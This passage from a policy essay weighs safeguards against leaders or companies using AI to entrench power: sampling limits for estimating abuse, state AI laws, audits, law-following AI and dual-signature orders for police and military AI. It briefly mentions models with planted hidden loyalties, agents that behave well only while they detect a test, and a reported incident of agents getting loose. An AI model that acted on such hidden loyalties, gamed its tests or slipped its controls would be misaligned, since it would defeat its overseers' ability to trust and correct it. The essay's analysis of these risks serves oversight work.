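The test for safeguards uses q, the share of cases in which preventive powers lead to entrenchment, but the cases here are too selective a sample to estimate it. Section 702 and the Refah ban are famous because people fought over them, and aircraft certification is included partly because it has a good reputation. Thousands of routine powers, such as a city's authority to close an unsafe bridge, are missing.

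Even a random sample would have to be large. If nobody had ever used any of four randomly chosen powers to entrench their rule, the true rate could still be as high as 53 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The decision in the earlier invented example depended on whether q was above or below 1 percent. To rule out a rate above 1 percent, researchers would need about 300 randomly chosen powers without any case of entrenchment. They would also have to be sure of finding every case, which is doubtful for secret programs.

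The number of abuses also depends on the unit counted. The FBI's improper searches were all made under one law, Section 702, so a researcher could count them as 278,000 abuses or as one abused power. Neither count shows that any official used Section 702 to stay in office, so the right count for estimating q might be zero.

Researchers could gather better evidence by listing every preventive power that a set of countries created over a long period, such as 1950 to 2000, whether or not it became controversial, and following each one for 25 years. They would record who could renew it, whether anyone used it against political rivals, and how long any correction took. They could also start from V-Dem's list of democratic declines and check how many leaders relied on a preventive power that already existed when they took office. This second study would address the central fear of civil-liberties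 critics more directly than any count of expired emergencies.

Comparing American states would be quicker. All fifty governors faced the same pandemic under different emergency laws, and several legislatures, including those of Kentucky and Ohio, later tightened their rules. If emergencies were shorter where legislators had to approve them, and deaths were no higher, that would be a strong argument for outside approval. Researchers would have to account for party control, since a legislature run by the governor's own party may approve any emergency the governor declares.

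## Safeguards that bind the powerful and keep courts working

A rule that ends an emergency unless the legislature approves it ought to suit both camps. It restrains a governor who wants to stay in power, and it gives nobody new authority over the public. A legislature looking for other safeguards like it could ask five questions about each proposal:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. Who decides, and who reviews the decision?
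3. Does it expire?
4. Does it preserve evidence, and leave people able to sue?
5. Can it be undone?

A safeguard against lock-in has to bind the people who could cause it, such as presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies. If it also binds everyone else, it takes away more freedom and needs more inspectors. Whoever reviews a decision should not answer to the person who made it. Evidence matters because a court can do little for a victim who never learns of the harm, or who sues after the agency responsible has deleted its files.

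Expiry dates suit powers better than limits on power. An authority to inspect laboratories, for example, should lapse unless legislators renew it. But if a rule against one person commanding the whole army lapsed after two years, someone plotting to seize power would only need to wait for it to expire. Voters should be able to remove a safeguard that works badly, but the official it restrains should not be able to cancel it alone.

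### What is law and what is only proposed

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has protected some whistleblowers at AI companies since January 2026. Illinois's SB 315 relies on independent audits. Companies have so far only pledged to let outside evaluators work within their laboratories. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

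Forethought's measures against AI-enabled coups, a requirement that government AI refuse unlawful orders, and the limits on emergency powers in Frazier's piece for the Cato Institute are all proposals. However, *Law-Following AI* reports that leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, and Pennsylvania applies a time limit similar to Frazier's to every emergency. Some duties to keep logs and hear appeals also exist, but they have large exceptions.

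| Safeguard | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Who decides and reviews | Needs an expiry date? | Helps a later plaintiff? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and audits to stop AI helping a coup | Proposed | Developers, officials, commanders | Developers and governments write rules; outsiders audit | No | Yes, if the logs survive | Yes, though one party can't rewrite a contract alone |
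| Wider access to capabilities | Proposed | Developers | Developers or governments choose who gets access | No | A little, because outsiders can spot misuse | Not once a capability is public |
| Government AI that refuses unlawful orders | Proposed | Officials who use it | Testers before use; courts interpret the law | No | Yes, with a new right to sue | Yes, by retraining or replacing it |
| SB 53 whistleblower protection | Law | Frontier developers | Employees report; courts review retaliation | No | Yes, it protects witnesses | By California's legislature or Congress |
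| SB 315 audits | State measure | Developers | Independent auditors | No, but auditors should rotate | Yes, if courts can get the reports | By legislators |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledge | Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies admit them | No | Yes, they could testify | By either company at any time |
| Frazier's emergency limits | Proposed | Governors | A technical body, then the legislature | Yes, built in | Somewhat, through published findings | By legislators |
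| Logs and appeals for government AI | Partly in place | Agencies | Agencies keep records; courts review | No | Yes, this is their main purpose | Easily, where they rest on executive policy |

The legally binding measures mostly apply to companies. A state legislature can't decide who may command the US Army's AI, so the people best placed to entrench themselves face the fewest of these limits.

### Keeping AI from helping a coup

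Forethought wants developers to train their AI systems to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, evade a company's security, or plant hidden loyalties in AI. Government contracts would include the same rules. Relying on existing law would leave a gap, because planting a hidden loyalty may not be a crime. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers and fit autonomous weapons with an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgment. More tentatively, Forethought suggests never allowing such weapons to fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising.

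These rules restrain the powerful and place very little burden on ordinary people, though enforcement could add to it. Planning a coup can look like ordinary lobbying, and the pattern may appear only after many sessions, so Forethought recommends that reviewers study logs of how people use the systems. A company that reviewed the public's conversations this way would be monitoring people's politics. Such review is much easier to defend when it covers only the few executives, engineers and officials who can use systems without the normal restrictions.

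Audits for hidden loyalties raise fewer privacy concerns because the auditors study the model. They would need access to its internal workings, its training data, and the code with its change history. Forethought also suggests recording a digital fingerprint, a short string computed from the finished model, and storing it in several safe places. If anyone later altered the model, its fingerprint would no longer match, and a court could use the mismatch as evidence years afterwards. But a model that was disloyal from the start would still match its fingerprint, so fingerprinting can't replace the audit.

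Wider access is the hardest of Forethought's proposals to judge. An official is less dangerous if the opposition, the courts and outside auditors have AI as good as hers. But every additional holder might leak its system. If each of five holders independently has a 2 percent chance of losing a dangerous system to criminals in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 10 percent. Curl and Rozenshtein add that spreading AI among more actors can make rules harder to enforce.

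Forethought proposes treating each capability differently. Most people could have AI that is good at political strategy, since a monopoly on it would be dangerous and widespread use probably wouldn't be. People who secure hospitals and power grids would get hacking tools before anyone else. Weapons research would stay restricted, but several branches of government would monitor it. This is sensible, although one general-purpose model may be good at all three. Its developer would then have to separate the skills reliably, and couldn't undo a mistake after releasing the model to the public.

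### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* illustrates its proposal with a prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner can't reach his lawyer in time, and his sight is permanently damaged. He can sue the warden under a federal civil-rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages.

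Suppose an AI agent runs the prison and forges the same note. The civil-rights law allows suits against a "person," and the agent isn't one. The medical staff believed the note, so they are probably not liable either. If the state has strong immunity, the prisoner has nobody left to sue.

The example should trouble advocates of redress as much as anyone who fears a coup. A human employee who breaks the law for an employer is still responsible for it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on this principle of agency law. An AI agent doesn't fear punishment as a human employee would, so it might obey the law only when a violation could get its boss into trouble. The proposed solution is to test agents before they take on sensitive government work and reject those that don't reliably refuse illegal orders, much as the FBI won't hire people with felony convictions.

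*Law-Following AI* pairs this with remedies. Congress could let people sue the federal government when an agent that was not built to follow the law harms them, and courts could cancel official orders that such an agent issued. Neither would do much for this prisoner. He is in a state prison, so he would need a similar right to sue the state, and canceling the order would not restore his sight.

AI systems already have considerable legal knowledge. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. It is harder to test whether AI systems obey the law, because an agent that detects a test may behave well only until the test ends.

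A more basic problem is that a law-following agent serves whoever controls the law. In 2012, an agent in Hungary's justice ministry might well have carried out the properly enacted statute retiring judges at 62 until the EU court ruled against it. In Warsaw in November 2026, an agent controlling the Constitutional Tribunal's doors would have had to decide whether Bogdan Święczkowski was still the tribunal's president, a question on which lawyers and the tribunal's own judges were each divided.

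Developers could train an agent to predict what the courts would decide, but a ruler who captured the courts would also control the agent. Forethought also warns that if a supreme court claimed the right to run the army, generals would ignore it, but AI trained to defer to the court might obey. The agent could instead predict what honest judges would say, a better but much vaguer standard. Someone would also have to choose whether the agent reads laws literally or according to their purpose, and that choice would affect millions of decisions at once.

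Kolt expects AI agents to help write and interpret laws as well as obey them. A ruler might use one set of agents to draft a decree and another to enforce it, without any official reading it closely.

Law-following AI therefore protects well against a president who orders something plainly illegal, but poorly against one who spends two years changing the law. Even then, it would force the president to act through public statutes, which journalists can report and opponents can challenge while the courts still work.

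*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the problem that existing law also permits some things that are harmless only on a human scale. A clerk may lawfully read one citizen's public posts, but AI agents could read everyone's, so limits like those EFF wants would still matter. Strict obedience to the law can also do harm, as in O'Keefe and colleagues' example of a weapon that wrongly refuses to fire on a lawful target and endangers the soldiers relying on it. Some participants at the workshop also feared that giving AI legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build it. A legislature can avoid that by keeping those companies liable as well.

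### People who can report from inside

SB 53 protects employees at frontier developers who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. If the company punishes them for reporting, they can sue. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

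SB 53's whistleblower protection suits both camps unusually well, because it gives no official power over what anyone may build and protects a witness whom a court may need later. But the law defines catastrophic risk mainly in terms of weapons of mass destruction, AI that commits serious crimes without real human oversight, and AI that escapes control. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive has not escaped control, since it does what its developer wants. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of illegal conduct, so it helps only if planting the loyalty was illegal. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

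The easiest improvement would be to also protect reports of hidden loyalties and attempts to seize power, but that would not help if the company replaced its safety staff with AI. Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert several independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. An alert about an executive with unrestricted access could be valuable, but in a public chatbot the same feature would also flag novelists and historians who ask about coups for their work.

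Auditors and embedded evaluators can look for what employees miss or are afraid to report, but they may come to depend on the company they are checking. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for advising it. Enron collapsed the next year after a large accounting fraud, and Congress then banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

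There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how honestly they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and their plants reduced their pollution.

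AI audits could copy this arrangement, and SB 315's value will depend partly on who chooses the auditors. Random assignment also keeps officials from choosing a hostile auditor for a company they dislike. It can't solve everything, because a search for hidden loyalties may be harder to repeat than a smokestack reading. Few people are qualified to do such a search, and many of them have worked for the companies they would inspect.

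Embedded evaluators can notice problems sooner than an auditor who visits occasionally. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had gotten loose in July 2026, and someone independent watching every day might have caught this earlier. A former evaluator could also testify in court years later. But a company that has only pledged to host evaluators can choose friendly ones or end the arrangement. If it falsely claimed to be hosting them, a state might sue it for deceiving the public, but the lawsuit would probably not force it to let them in. A law making the evaluators permanent would fix these weaknesses, provided that no single official appointed them all.

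### Emergency limits and lasting records

Frazier wants four limits on emergency powers over AI, including the deadline of about 14 days for legislative approval. Declaring an emergency would take more than public alarm or a company's warning, and might require findings from a technical body independent of the company involved. An approved declaration would expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The legislature would also list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as taking over private property.

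Three of these limits are easy to support, but the ban on taking over property goes a little too far. If AI agents were shutting down hospitals from a data center whose owner refused to act, a governor might need to take control of the building. A legislature could let her switch off a named system for 48 hours and require a judge to review the order before she could extend it. That would deal with the emergency without letting her run the data center herself. The owner could also challenge the technical body's written findings in court.

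Logs and appeals restrain government in ordinary times. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use and to give people affected by it a human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and a later administration can withdraw it without Congress. The EU's AI Act will require public authorities using high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but those duties do not yet apply. The act also exempts military and national security uses.

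Six months is a very short time for a court case. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years before the government conceded that a debt was invalid, and the most damaging documents came out even later. Caputo's proposed file on each model's tests and versions would need to be kept for at least as long as the time limit for suing. Keeping everything is also risky, because a government could use ten years of records about benefit claimants to harass them. Agencies could keep the orders, model versions and reasons for many years, and let only a court open the personal details.

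### Two approvals for one order

A rule could bar any single official from commanding AI systems in the police or army without logged approval from a second institution. This follows Forethought's suggestion that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons should need several people's consent, with a possible veto for a court. The rule would cover orders to use force, detain people, follow a named person, or change who may give orders, but not patrol schedules.

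For the police, the second institution could be a judge, as with a search warrant. For the army, it could be a legislative panel that includes the opposition. The systems would act only with digital signatures from both institutions. A weapon could still shoot down an incoming missile immediately, but other urgent orders would lapse within hours if the panel did not confirm them. Both institutions and a court archive would keep copies of the log.

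Suppose police drones follow a journalist home from a protest, and a police robot holds her for two days. Under current US law, she might never prove who ordered it, and a judge might dismiss her case if she couldn't show that anyone had watched her. The log would give her the order, its author, the stated reasons and the judge's answer. If the judge never approved the order, the missing signature would be enough to show that it was unlawful, and she wouldn't have to prove that the police chief disliked her reporting. The statute should also require officials to notify her within a fixed period and let her sue the police department itself. Otherwise the log could go unread, or an official's immunity could leave her without compensation.

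The two-signature rule would slow a seizure of power, giving other people time to act. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. About two and a half hours later, the 190 lawmakers who had gotten inside voted unanimously to demand its end. Some commanders had refused orders, and many soldiers moved slowly. Obedient machines might have sealed the building before the lawmakers arrived. Under the rule, Yoon would have needed the assembly's own panel to approve an order to surround the building.

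A body that can only refuse is also a poor tool for taking power. The panel couldn't deploy the drones by itself, so the rule adds less danger than a new agency with inspectors and licenses would. The rule still adds some danger, because a panel that sided with plotters could stop the army from defending an elected government.

Several things could make the rule fail:

- The same party might control both institutions. If an independent panel would approve an illegal order one time in five, a panel of the president's allies might approve it four times in five.
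- Approval could become automatic. The US court that authorizes foreign intelligence surveillance refused only about a dozen of some 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, although officials revised or withdrew some weak ones first.
- A president could call every order urgent, or use human troops and private contractors whom the rule does not cover.
- A supplier could build in a way around the second signature, which is one reason to use several suppliers and test the systems independently.

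The United States would have particular trouble applying the half of the rule that covers the army. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the head of any second institution within the executive branch. Caputo also notes that the administration has moved some career officials into posts where it can dismiss them at will. A congressional panel would be more independent, but courts might find its veto violated *INS v. Chadha* or the president's authority as commander in chief. A US president can already order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval.

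Other constitutions allow more legislative control. The German government normally needs parliament's consent before sending armed forces into operations abroad. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then ask parliament and withdraw the troops if parliament refuses. Germany has worked this way since a 1994 Constitutional Court ruling. Legislative approval of military orders is therefore practical, at least for decisions that can wait a few days, but nobody has tried it for orders that AI systems carry out in seconds.

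In the United States, the part of the rule that covers police is the better place to start. Judges already approve searches, and a state could adopt the rule for its own police without settling who commands the army. Adopting it there would also show how often judges refuse, how long they take, and whether officials find ways around them.

### Measures that restrict everyone

Measures that bind the whole population remain disputed even when they are well designed. A legislature could, for example, make it illegal to possess an AI agent that isn't built to follow the law. The ban would stop some criminals, but enforcing it would mean finding out what software people keep on their own computers. *Law-Following AI* lists this option but leaves open how far to restrict private users, and it warns that strict limits on who may have powerful AI could create risks of their own.

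Monitoring computing power is the more serious proposal. Law-Following AI describes mechanisms built into chips that could block unauthorized uses, much as an iPhone's hardware lets Apple control which apps people install. Such chips could enforce a ban on secret military projects, while no whistleblower law can guarantee that a ban is obeyed. But they do badly on most of the five questions. They would bind every owner of a covered chip, and whoever held the keys could decide what the owners may run. A legislature could put an expiry date on the legal authority to use the locks, but the locks would remain in chips already sold unless someone had designed a way to remove them.

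Dividing the keys among several institutions and covering only the chips in the largest data centers would both help. Many civil-liberties critics might accept a duty to report very large training runs if the reports revealed nothing about users and the duty expired unless renewed by a vote. They would still reject a lock that someone could later extend to ordinary computers.

These narrower limits work only while dangerous AI needs a huge data center. If a small group could one day build it on ordinary equipment, better audits and more signatures wouldn't settle how a government should respond. That depends partly on how cheap dangerous AI becomes, which researchers can measure, and partly on whether people would rather risk an attack by a small group or live under a government able to stop every such attack.
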